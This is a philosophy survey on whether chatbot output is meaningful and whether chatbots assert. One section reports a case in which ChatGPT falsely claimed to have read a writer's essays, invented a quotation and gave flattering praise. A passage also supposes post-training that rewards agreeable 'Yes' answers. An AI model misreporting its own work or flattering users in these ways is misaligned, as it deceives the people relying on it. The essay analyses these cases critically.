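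They argue that because a model learns to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs it has are about correlations between tokens, and any implicit intention it has is to predict the next one. Without independent evidence about the trained network, this is the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe.

A more interesting argument rests on a comparison between how Sita and a chatbot answer someone who wants to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. Sita thinks of the neighbourhood, remembers which train goes where, and chooses words to express what she remembers. She may be able to word her answer in several ways, but they all express the same proposition. A chatbot selects from candidate tokens with some randomness, which its engineers control through a setting called temperature. Different tokens can lead to different claims, so the chatbot might name the right train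 on one run and the wrong one on another in answer to the same question.

The contrast is fair when the answers vary like this. If a model gives the same route on nearly every run and varies only the wording, its behaviour is closer to Sita's, and the randomness alone doesn't rule out that stored information about the route is guiding it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that the stored information is about the route, because a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, processes numbers that could equally encode protein sequences or a fish's brain activity, and it cannot distinguish between these.

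### Ersatz meaning

If chatbots print meaningless strings, we need to explain why people understand them and learn things from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that readers supply the meaning themselves. Suppose Sita finds an ant's trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window". She will probably read it automatically and think of either an animal or a piece of sports equipment, even if she knows an ant made it. In effect, she pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it. If pressed, she will admit that the trail doesn't mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she attributes to it *ersatz meaning*.

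The pretence can be useful. If a reader has asked about flying mammals, taking "bat" in the answer to mean the animal makes the answer relevant and likely to be informative. Taking it to mean the sports equipment makes the answer obviously false. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a reader who chose the sports equipment would have made poor use of the answer, not misunderstood it, because the model didn't intend either meaning.

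They don't claim to have a full account of how this produces knowledge. If nobody asserts the output, it isn't testimony, so the reader can't learn from it the way people learn from a teacher's word. Grice's idea of natural meaning may help explain how the reader could still learn from it. A doctor can tell from measles spots that a patient is ill, though nobody means anything by the spots, because the illness causes them. Similarly, a chatbot's answer might be good evidence about Chad if the facts about Chad affected what people wrote, and what they wrote affected the model.

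This makes ersatz meaning a more believable account of how we learn from chatbots, but it weakens the comparison with the ant, because someone who reads the ant's trail has no reason to check the window. Pretending that a text has an author doesn't make it reliable, so whatever makes a chatbot's answers reliable must lie in the model and its history. We also have to read the marks as English to learn from them. A defender of meaningful output could reasonably ask what is still missing when the English reading is both the natural one and the one on which the sentences are systematically informative. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that there is nobody whose interpretation ours could agree with.

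### Whether "bat" always gets the same vector

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that a language model encodes the letters of "bat" in the same *vector*, or list of numbers, whether the word refers to a mammal or to sports equipment. If so, an internal state involving this vector couldn't determine which kind of bat an output was about.

The claim that each word has a single vector is right about the first step of processing. A transformer looks up each token in a table and retrieves the same vector every time, called the input embedding. But at each later layer, a mechanism called attention updates the vector with information from other tokens. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy in support of the single-vector claim. However, *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) attributes this limitation to isolated word embeddings and adds that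 transformers are not restricted to them. When Lake and Murphy gave BERT, an early transformer, the sentence "She swims toward the bank", its vector for "bank" was closer to those for "shore" and "beach" than to those for "treasury" and "ATM". They cautioned that this was not a very difficult test, because a vector can move towards the right meaning without representing it in detail.

The evidence is now considerably broader. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested 21 models with homonyms, which are words with unrelated meanings. They used ten sentences for each of a word's two senses and measured the angles between its vectors in different sentences, layer by layer. Their disambiguation score is:

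D = S_same − S_cross

*S_same* is the average similarity between uses of the word in the same sense, and *S_cross* is the average between uses in different senses. Both are in degrees and corrected for how similar random words are in the same sentences. If a word had one vector throughout the network, its uses would all be equally similar and *D* would be close to zero. For English, Llama-3.1-8B scored 16.9 at its best layer and Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 15.1 at its best. DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, had the highest score, 25.3. Scores for Chinese were generally lower, and the smallest GPT-2 model reached only 1.9.

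Some of this separation might be grammatical, because half of the homonyms had senses in different parts of speech, like "fly" the insect and "fly" the verb. But Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, had already compared senses within a single part of speech. They trained simple classifiers to identify a word's sense from its BERT vector. Across 401 words, the classifiers averaged an accuracy score (F1) of 0.76, against 0.44 for always guessing the most common sense. BERT also placed unrelated senses, such as "bat" the mammal and "bat" the sports equipment, further apart than related ones, such as "chicken" the animal and "chicken" the meat.

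Showing that a network uses these differences is harder. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, copied internal states from one sentence of a pair into the other. When they did this in late layers, about 95 per cent of the ten most probable next tokens matched those for the source sentence. However, one of their example pairs is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The models they tested use only earlier words to process each word, so their states at "bank" are identical in the two sentences, and swapping them couldn't change anything. Swapping the states at the last word would have an effect, but it would transfer information about money and fishing in general. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the models use a distinct state for each sense of "bank".

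When a model writes "bat" instead of processing it as input, it computes the state that leads to the word at the previous position, before it has looked up the vector for "bat". After a question about flying mammals, that state already depends on the question. So the fixed input vector is the wrong place to look for an implicit intention to write about one kind of bat.

The single-vector claim is false of the relevant states, so it can't support the premise that language models lack implicit intentions. The premise could still be true. A state might separate two uses of "bat" only because they occur among different words, and that doesn't by itself give us reason to think the state is about mammals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye anticipate this by arguing that any set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations. The question of what could make one interpretation correct applies to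 inner representation in general, however many vectors "bat" has.

### English*

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also use the idea that the same marks could have different interpretations. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings, and that produces the same body of text. A model trained on this text would plausibly end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English, and would give the same outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that language models are causally sensitive only to statistical features that normally accompany text that makes sense to readers, and not to whether their output makes sense.

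But the community would not produce the same text. If "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" meant in English* that penguins cannot fly, people would write it in books about birds and leave it out of atlases. Meanings affect which sentences people write, and so they affect the training data. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold the text fixed, which removes the only route by which meaning could make a difference to the model. The same method would show that a thermometer isn't sensitive to temperature, since its reading would stay the same if we changed the temperature but held the mercury still.

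They could avoid this objection with a subtler reinterpretation. In the book that begins with the ant, Putnam shows how to reassign what words refer to without changing the circumstances in which any whole sentence is true. "Cat" can refer to cherries and "mat" to trees, with compensating changes elsewhere, so that "A cat is on a mat" is still true in the same circumstances. Speakers of this English* would have no reason to write differently from English speakers, so a model trained on their text would be the same.

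However, this version also casts doubt on whether human speakers' words mean anything. A child growing up in the community would hear the same sounds and see the same animals at the same times as an English child. Since brains respond to physical signals, the two children's brains should develop in the same way. If this sameness shows that the model's words are meaningless, it seems to show that the children's are too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the English child has the concept of a cat, which fixes what "cat" means, but they would then need to explain what makes that concept about cats and not cherries. If they appeal to the child's surroundings or history, they would also need to explain why nothing similar could work for a model.

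A child who misunderstands "cat" can point at the wrong animal and be corrected, whereas a model that has learned only from text has contact with cats only through what people have written about them. This may well make its grasp of many words poorer or less secure, but it would take a separate argument to show that such contact cannot give words any meaning at all.

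## The view that words keep their meaning whatever produces them

Externalists think the word "cat" can refer to cats even when its user's only contact with cats is through other people's writing. Much of the case for this view comes from proper names, and philosophers made it decades before language models existed.

### A name's history

In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), the philosopher Saul Kripke described how a name can reach people who know almost nothing about its bearer. Somebody first attaches the name to a thing, in an event Kripke compared to a baptism, and other people pick up the name and pass it on. For example, the government of Chad renamed Fort-Lamy "N'Djamena", and officials, journalists and teachers spread the new name. A pupil in Oslo who hears it in class can use it to refer to the city, even if the pupil knows no true facts about the place, because a chain of uses leads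 back to the renaming.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this picture to text generators using the example of a student called Luke. Luke knows of the mathematician Peano only from reading the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence is false, because Gödel proved this. Luke then texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He seems to have said something false about Peano. If his word "Peano" referred to whoever fitted his beliefs, he would have said something true about Gödel. So the word refers to Peano because of the name's history, whatever Luke believes about the proof.

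General words seem to work in a similar way. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is another compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those were the liquids people had used it for. Putnam also observed that many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the remark is false, so "beech" still refers to beeches in that person's speech. Such speakers rely on experts to determine which trees the word refers to.

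Suppose a model trains on the sentence Luke read and prints "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic." Sceptics say that a model receives only the forms of words, and that forms don't determine what words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the forms in the training text have a history of use, which determines what they refer to whether or not the model has access to it. If they are right, even the octopus on the telegraph cable might produce a word "coconut" that refers to coconuts, although it couldn't recognise one. This doesn't quite contradict Bender and Koller, who asked whether a system could learn how words relate to the world, because Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the system's words stand in that relation.

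They don't claim to have shown that language models' words refer. On their view, it depends on whether a model belongs to a community whose uses of "Peano" go back to Peano, and they think chatbots at least look like members because chatbots converse in ordinary ways. To show that isolation from the world is no obstacle, they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with the outside is a screen for reading and sending text. Izzy gradually learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." We naturally think that he has joined our linguistic community and can refer to Peano, but this may be because he is a human being who wants to get out. The story makes a good case that a speaker can refer without perceiving anything but text, but it is weaker evidence that words can refer without a speaker.

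### The intention to keep a name's referent

Kripke himself thought a chain needs more than repetition. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides it would suit a pet aardvark has not continued the chain that leads to the emperor. Kripke therefore required that people who pick up a name intend to use it with the same referent as the person they heard it from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that one can intend to refer to something without knowing anything about its nature, so externalism doesn't by itself remove the need for an intention.

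Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight. Luke can't need to intend to refer to whoever fits his beliefs about Peano, because then he would have referred to Gödel. Nor can he need to think "I am using this name as my community uses it", because small children use names successfully without thinking about communities or reference. At most, a speaker needs an implicit intention to go along with the word's established use. Luke clearly has that intention and ants clearly don't, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models do, since intending might require consciousness, a sense of self or goals of one's own. They only warn against demanding more of models than of children.

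Millière and Buckner describe several attempts to do without the intention. Koch argues that a model's design can replace it, because engineers build models to reproduce the patterns of earlier use, which secures the continuity that Kripke wanted. Pepp drops the requirement and points to cases where people refer to something without meaning to.

But repeating a name doesn't settle which use of it a model is continuing. If a user writes three paragraphs about an aardvark called Napoleon and asks for a fourth, the model will probably print something like "Napoleon rolled in the mud." Nearly all the uses of "Napoleon" in its training text lead back to the emperor, yet this one presumably refers to the aardvark, if it refers to anything. A defender of Koch or Pepp could say that the model is continuing the user's chain and not the one that leads back to the emperor. That seems right, but the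 defender needs to explain what in the model's processing makes it so.

### An externalism made for machines

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that standard externalism is still too closely modelled on people. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), they discuss *metasemantics*, the study of what gives words or other signs their content. If the explanation for people involves communicative intentions and AI systems have none, AI systems need a different explanation, perhaps one that appeals to their programmers' intentions. If the explanation for people involves perception and action, the machine version might involve data input and output. They add that if AI systems become different enough from us, there may be no single account that explains content in both.

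They also need a way to choose among the possible accounts. Their suggestion, from an earlier book, is roughly that we should prefer accounts on which the people who interpret a system gain as much knowledge as possible. Suppose a program labels a loan applicant "high risk", and bank staff take this to mean that the applicant is likely to default. If they come to know who is likely to default by reading the label this way, that is a reason to think the label has this content.

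Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, object to looking to the interpreter for meaning because wind could blow sand into the shape of a sentence. A reader would find it just as intelligible as the same sentence written by a person, but the marks would mean nothing. Cappelen and Dever may have an answer, since a reader who takes the marks as a sentence and believes it doesn't gain knowledge, even if it happens to be true. It is less clear what they should say when different readers could learn different things. A sociologist might find that the "high risk" label reliably picks out people from poor districts, and could gain knowledge by reading it that way. If the developers trained the program on records of defaults, its history would favour the bank's reading, but then the history seems to determine the meaning more than the interpreters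 do.

### Libraries, photocopiers and new names

Lederman and Mahowald develop the psychologist Alison Gopnik's suggestion that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries. They call this view *bibliotechnism*. According to it, models pass on what people have written but have no beliefs, desires or intentions, just as a library contains information about Shakespeare but has no opinions about him.

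When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words have what Lederman and Mahowald call basic meaning, which only a being with attitudes such as beliefs and intentions can produce. Copies of the page have derivative meaning. If a page comes loose, drifts into a faulty photocopier and sets it off, the words on the copy still refer to Shakespeare, although nobody intended to make a copy. The example shows that a particular piece of text can have meaning without anyone intending to produce it. It doesn't show that meaning could exist without anybody's intentions, since a person wrote the original.

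A chatbot differs from a photocopier because much of what it prints is new. Lederman and Mahowald explore this difference with simpler programs. The first picks single words at random from a large collection of text and copies them out. Each word inherits its meaning, but the strings are nearly always gibberish. If the program ever prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald think the string as a whole means nothing, because the words are in that order by chance. The second program takes a whole sentence and swaps its names for others. Given the line about Shakespeare, it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564." That sentence is new and false, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence.

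Lederman and Mahowald propose that a new sentence inherits its meaning when the system producing it is causally sensitive to whether its source text is intelligible. Preserving grammar is not enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but unintelligible. As a rough test, they ask whether the system would reliably print intelligible text if it had learned from intelligible text, and whether it would print gibberish if it had learned from gibberish. Language models very probably pass both parts. They could do so while getting many facts wrong, since "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is false but intelligible.

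Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem they consider serious for this account. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it probably didn't inherit that referent from the training text, since it's unlikely that anybody had called him that before. They also propose a harder task, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them. They expected models to manage this, but hadn't tested it systematically.

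The new name might get its referent from some other human intention, and Lederman and Mahowald consider several candidates. The raters who guide post-training have intentions, but base models, which are not trained on their ratings, also seem to print meaningful text. The developers' intentions might supply the referent, just as a thermometer can indicate a temperature that nobody has ever thought of because its makers intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But suppose that one team built a model to estimate how probable sentences are, and another team built the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model printed meaningful names. Finally, the user who wrote the prompt may intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to whoever fits the description. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same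 prompt.

They find it simpler to suppose that the model intends the name for Robespierre. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well enough. For anyone who gives this theory some credence, new names are some evidence that language models have intentions. But there may be a simpler explanation that doesn't involve intentions. The words that describe Marion Starlight all have inherited meanings, and English has a familiar way of introducing a name by describing its bearer. If a sentence can inherit its structure from the training text, perhaps a passage can inherit this way of introducing a name. It is less clear that this explains names for the parts of a new picture, because those names have to attach to something on the screen, though "the triangle at the top left" is also a description.

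### Meaning from relations among concepts

Some expressions have meaning but no referent. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, mention "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion", and add that we can reason about a king of San Francisco, who doesn't exist but would probably live in the Presidio. Even for ordinary things, they doubt that we learn a word by learning its referents. We could recognise a postage stamp made of clear glass, or one that grew wings and flew the letter to its destination, even if we had never considered such a thing. It is a stamp because somebody pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered.

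On this view, a concept's meaning comes mainly from its *conceptual role*, or how it relates to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill borrow an example from the philosopher Ned Block. The equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without exactly defining them, and most people who use it could say little about what force ultimately is. A model that predicts that people will stick stamps on letters, and that letters will reach an address, has learned part of the role of "stamp".

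Piantadosi and Hill think that text can teach a model such roles because people's concepts shaped the text, much as physicists can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They cite evidence that a model trained only on text can learn much about how similar colours are to one another. The octopus would lack parts of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, but could have others. To find out which roles a model has learned, we would need to study how its internal states are related, not just its training objective.

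Twin Earth is the main difficulty for this view. People on the two planets draw the same inferences from "water", so the word has the same role on both, but it refers to different liquids. If a word's meaning were only its role, meaning couldn't explain why "Water is H₂O" is true when we say it and false when they do. Millière and Buckner add that Block's own version of the theory included links to perception and action as well as links between concepts, and that if every link contributes to meaning, a small change of mind about letters threatens to change the meaning of "stamp" and of everything connected with it.

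Piantadosi and Hill can accept part of the Twin Earth objection, because they treat reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role and don't deny that it matters for some words. The best view might combine theirs with Kripke's, so that a word's history explains which city "N'Djamena" refers to and its role explains how well a model can reason about that city.

### Three incompatible claims

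Stone and Stojnić think that most of these accounts concede too much to the idea that meaning depends on minds. They present the dispute as three claims:

1. What chatbots print is meaningful.
2. It can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

The claims can't all be true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first. In a later book, Cappelen and Dever reject the third and hold that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent that believes and wants things. Stone and Stojnić object that this doesn't explain what a communicative intention in ChatGPT would be.

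They support the third claim by arguing that post-training rewards the text raters tend to prefer, which may have little to do with conveying a particular proposition. Suppose the reward favours answers that begin with "Yes", and a user asks which of P and Q is right and adds "I think it's P." The system might print "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. On its own, the inference from the training signal to what the trained system lacks is rather quick. But Stone and Stojnić don't depend on it, because they reject the second claim for people as well as for chatbots.

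Stone and Stojnić use two stories about a doctor to show that words can mean something their speaker didn't have in mind. In the first, Dr. X wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at 6 pm. He looks at his watch, which reads 4 pm, points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago. The nurse gives the medication to Jane at 7 pm, and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. In the second story, Dr. X sends the nurse a text message meant for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." The nurse carries out a medical test at 4 pm. Stone and Stojnić think it would be bizarre to tell the nurse that the message only seemed to mean something.

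The first story makes it plausible that what a speaker says can differ from what they have in mind. The second is less convincing, because one could say that the message was about a school test and the nurse misread it. In both stories, Dr. X intended to communicate something in English, so someone who accepts the second claim can allow that an intention sometimes fails and still insist that there must be one.

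Slips of the tongue come closer to what Stone and Stojnić need. Suppose a quiz contestant knows that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says, "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The answer is false and earns no points. The contestant didn't intend to say "rats", but the word still had its usual meaning. Stone and Stojnić explain this with a standard psychological model of speech, in which thinking of one concept also activates related words, and the speaker says the most active one. On their account, the contestant's word is "rats" because this process selected the entry for "rats" in the contestant's mental dictionary. That entry has its meaning because it is connected, through earlier speakers, to the word's first use.

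Stone and Stojnić argue that a language model also selects words from a learned store, with similar connections to earlier use. The noise "racket" and the tennis "racket" are two words with separate histories, and a model that processes them differently can select one and not the other. The same would apply to the name of Napoleon the aardvark, if the model's internal states distinguish it from the emperor's. We can treat a chess program's output as chess moves although the program doesn't intend to follow the rules, and Stone and Stojnić think we can treat a chatbot's output as English in the same way.

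Words such as "she" and "him" seem to depend on a speaker's intention more than "rats" does. Stone and Stojnić reply that rules of language assign their referents. One of their examples is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". If listeners looked for the most sensible intention, they would readily take "her" to mean Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the odd reading is forced by a rule that when a sentence draws a parallel between two clauses, an object pronoun in the second refers to the object of the first.

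This is quite good evidence that rules constrain pronouns, but not that rules always determine what a pronoun refers to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Stanley if the speaker is drawing a parallel, but to Phil if Liz was reacting to what Phil did. The rules give an answer only once the sentence has one structure or the other. Stone and Stojnić would probably say that the process that produced the sentence decides which structure it has, though the speaker's intention is the more obvious candidate. Applying their answer to models would require evidence that models settle on one structure when they write such a sentence, which is a stronger claim than that they distinguish two kinds of racket.

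Stone and Stojnić conclude that it takes little for text to have meaning. A crowd of fast human typists, a mindless program that pastes together passages from a library, and ChatGPT could all produce the same conversation, and on their view its sentences would mean the same in each case. Marks made by wind and waves would still have no meaning, because wind and waves don't select words that have a history.

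### Essays that ChatGPT had not read

In June 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation, discussed at length by Stone and Stojnić, in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were best, ChatGPT printed, "I'll know by reading them, the same way an editor or agent would." She then sent a link to an essay. ChatGPT did not retrieve the text, but it printed that the piece was "stunning" and had "unflinching emotional clarity."

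After several more essays, Guinzburg grew suspicious and asked whether ChatGPT was really reading them, since its response to the last one had left out Madonna and Instagram. ChatGPT answered that it was reading "every word", and that a line about Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown" had stuck with it. She replied that the lines it quoted weren't in her essay. ChatGPT then printed an apology saying that it had been unable to open that essay, but implying that it had read others. According to Stone and Stojnić, it hadn't read those either.

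We naturally call several of these statements false, and only a sentence with content can be false. To catch the misquotation, Guinzburg had to understand the reply to mean that a certain phrase appeared in her essay, and notice that it did not. If the reply had no content, the essay could not have contradicted it. Correct answers need content too. Stone and Stojnić mention the journalist Ezra Klein, who used GPT-5 to look for children's camps. The camps it named were real, and he enrolled his children in one of them.

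This doesn't refute the view that readers supply all the meaning. Someone who holds that view can say that ChatGPT's reply was false on the reading Guinzburg naturally gave it. But they then have to treat "ChatGPT's statement was false" as shorthand for this, and they can't complain, without further explanation, that chatbot output is both meaningless and full of falsehoods. Stone and Stojnić find such paraphrases cumbersome, and they are, but a cumbersome description could still be correct.

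Even if ChatGPT's words have content, not every fault in the conversation is a falsehood. "Stunning" normally expresses the speaker's own taste and implies that the speaker has read the piece, so ChatGPT's praise would still be faulty even if readers agreed that Guinzburg's essay was stunning. "I" raises a different problem because it refers to whoever is speaking or writing, whereas "Madonna" can inherit its referent from the training text. We can't determine from other people's uses of "I" who, if anyone, was speaking or writing when ChatGPT printed "I am actually reading them."

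## The view that asserting takes more than the right sentence

Even if Stone and Stojnić are right, and ChatGPT's replies to Guinzburg meant exactly what they seem to mean, it is still unclear whether anyone told her anything. The sound engineer's sentence about N'Djamena is meaningful, but the engineer asserts nothing by saying it. Many philosophers think that chatbots also assert nothing, although they disagree about what is missing.

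### A sign for assertion

In the logical notation he published in 1879, Frege gave assertion its own sign. A horizontal line in front of a formula only presents the content. A vertical stroke at the left end of the line, which he called the judgement stroke, asserts it:

— A (presents the thought that A)

⊢ A (asserts that A)

The stroke applies to a whole formula, so placing it in front of "if A, then B" doesn't assert A. This is useful in a proof, because readers need to know which lines the author puts forward as true and which are only being considered.

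Donald Davidson argued in "Moods and Performances" (1979) that a sign like Frege's stroke could not guarantee assertion in everyday speech. If English had a special word that people added to a sentence only when they sincerely asserted it, actors, storytellers and jokers would start using it at once to sound as if they were asserting things. In a later paper he imagined an actor whose part requires him to shout that there is a fire and to insist that he means it. When a real fire breaks out in the theatre, the actor shouts the same words to warn the audience, but they think it is part of the play. Adding Frege's stroke wouldn't help him, because the script could have included that too.

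Frege could accept this. He wrote in 1918 that stage assertion is only sham assertion, just as stage thunder is only sham thunder, and he designed his sign for written proofs, whose readers normally assume that the author is serious. Dummett thought that conventions govern assertion, but that they cover the context as well as the words. This accounts for the theatre fairly well, since the audience knows it is watching a play. It works less well for someone who jokes without giving any outward clue. Davidson's argument seems right about any mark that a speaker can add at will.

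Language models illustrate Davidson's point. Phrases like "honestly" and "I've checked this" occur all over their training text, and they can reproduce them whether or not anyone has checked anything. When ChatGPT wrote that it was reading "every word", the phrase made its reply sound more sincere but gave Guinzburg no reason to think it was. However, his argument doesn't show that chatbots fail to assert, since the actor in the real fire is trying to warn people even though his words come from a script.

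Austin set such cases aside. He held that an actor's promise on stage is "hollow or void" in a peculiar way, and he called such uses parasitic on the normal use of language. Jacques Derrida objected in a 1971 lecture, "Signature Event Context", that Austin was treating as abnormal something that every speech act depends on. A couple can marry by saying "I do" only because the words belong to a formula that other people can recognise and repeat, and actors can say the words on stage for the same reason.

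John Searle replied that Derrida had confused using repeatable words with quoting them. This seems to be the right answer to anyone who thinks Derrida abolished that distinction, since a couple who say their vows at a registry office leave married and actors who say them on stage don't. Derrida himself said that intention would keep a place in the account, although it would no longer govern everything. His argument does remove one objection to chatbots, that they repeat formulas other people have used, because everyone who says "I promise" does the same.

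### Playing to win

In "Truth" (1959), Dummett compared truth with winning a game. We could explain chess to a stranger by describing how the pieces move and sorting the final positions into wins for White, wins for Black and draws. The stranger could then use the word "win" correctly without realising that the players are trying to win. Similarly, a theory might specify exactly when "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" is true, but leave out that people who assert it aim to say something true. Dummett thought that this aim is part of the concept of truth.

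The comparison suggests a worry about systems that learn by prediction. Suppose a program learns to predict chess moves from records of many games. It will tend to play good moves because the players in the records wanted to win. If we gave it records of people who were trying to lose, the same training method would produce a program that loses, and it would be predicting just as well. So there is a sense in which winning isn't the point of what the program does, even when it wins. But if its developers then trained it on whether it wins, this would be much harder to say.

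It also isn't obvious that every player must aim to win. A bored child who moves the pieces legally and doesn't care about the result is still playing chess, and can still lose. A liar aims to say something false and still makes an assertion. Some philosophers therefore think that what assertion requires beyond the right sentence is something in the speaker's mind, while others think it is the speaker's relation to a practice whose point is truth.

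### Belief and intention

In 1973, Bernard Williams described a machine that makes "assertions" but said the word belonged in heavy scare quotes, because our concept of assertion involves deciding whether to say what one believes. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) explains that, on this argument, a speaker can assert something sincerely only if they could have chosen to be insincere. A thermometer can't choose to mislead anyone, even though its reading can be wrong.

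This requires only that an asserter be able to have beliefs and to choose whether to express them. It doesn't have to believe what it asserts, since that would make lying impossible. In a 2024 article discussed by Williams and Bayne, Reto Gubelmann adds that language models lack both the intentions that speech acts need and interests of their own. His title says that speech acts are beyond them "for now", so he isn't claiming that no machine could ever perform one.

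These arguments may show little even if they succeed. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, agrees that current language models can't assert, but points out that an opponent can call what they do "quasi-assertion" instead. Boaz Miller and Ori Freiman compare an airport announcement by an employee with the same announcement by a computer. Passengers learn that the gate has changed in both cases, apparently in the same way. If the employee's beliefs and intentions play no part in how passengers learn this, it is hard to see why their absence from the computer should matter, except to how we define "assertion".

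A difference between the announcements may appear when something goes wrong. A passenger who misses a flight can ask the employee why she named the wrong gate, and the employee can be embarrassed, apologise or show that she had good reason to name it. It isn't clear that there is anyone to ask about the other announcement. But this difference concerns responsibility, and a defender of Bernard Williams would need to explain why responsibility requires belief.

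Williams and Bayne question the claim that chatbots have nothing like beliefs. They cite a 2024 study by Marks and Tegmark, who found directions in two models' internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along these directions led the models to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Other researchers had found internal states that trigger a task, such as naming a country's capital, a little as an intention does. Williams and Bayne think that having beliefs and intentions may be a matter of degree, as it may be for animals and young children, and they don't conclude that chatbots have them in full.

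### Whether an asserter must understand minds

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, argues that assertion requires intentions about other minds, and that language models can't have these. He takes no stand on whether they have other intentions. On an analysis like Grice's, someone who asserts that it is raining intends to cause a belief in the hearer. To intend this, a speaker needs some idea of what a belief is. Tiehen thinks this means knowing how beliefs work as causes, for example that someone who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry will take an umbrella. A system that doesn't understand causation therefore couldn't assert anything.

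To show that language models don't understand causation, he draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who holds that standard deep learning picks up correlations and can't derive causes from them. One of Tiehen's examples comes from church records kept in Murcia, in Spain, between 1600 and 1836. On a given day there was a 71 per cent higher probability of rain if the local church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think that drought explains this, because droughts led people to pray and also tended to precede rain. In Pearl's notation,

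P(rain | prayer) > P(rain)

does not imply

P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain)

where "do(prayer)" means that someone makes the church pray, whatever the weather has been. A list of prayers and rainy days fits the hypothesis that prayer causes rain as well as it fits the one about drought. To choose between them, a learner has to start with some causal assumptions, and Tiehen says that standard language models have none.

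This is a serious problem for anyone who has only the church records. But a language model also trains on texts in which people state causal conclusions and describe experiments. It may well train on the article in which the economists report what the records alone could not show. Perhaps it learns only to repeat such claims, but showing this would take an argument beyond Pearl's result about correlations. Post-training complicates the argument further, because the model produces answers and then changes in response to what follows, rather than passively reading a list. Tiehen accepts that Pearl's claim about deep learning is controversial and that models do fairly well on standard tests of understanding other minds, but he thinks they pass by a different kind of mechanism from ours.

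Tiehen's requirement may also be too strict for people. Many very young children answer questions about their day, but researchers still disagree about how well these children understand beliefs. Williams and Bayne add that even adults often seem to communicate by cruder methods than reasoning about each other's mental states. If asserting that it is raining requires a tacit theory of how beliefs cause actions, we may assert things less often than we think.

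### Rules and commitments

Timothy Williamson, the main defender of the knowledge standard, thinks that a single rule makes assertion what it is: one must assert something only if one knows it. The rule is *constitutive*, meaning that it helps define assertion, as the rules of chess define chess. A liar breaks the rule but still asserts, because the rule applies to what the liar says. But it doesn't apply to everyone who utters a declarative sentence. As *Assertion and Belief* (2026) notes, someone reading aloud only has to say what is on the page, whatever they know or believe.

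On this view, whether chatbots assert depends on whether the rule applies to them. Being able to judge a chatbot's answers by whether somebody knows them to be true doesn't show that it does. We can also judge a clock by whether it shows the right time, and few people think that clocks break rules. Some philosophers say that a speaker must understand the rule or commit to following it, which leads back to the disputes about understanding and intention.

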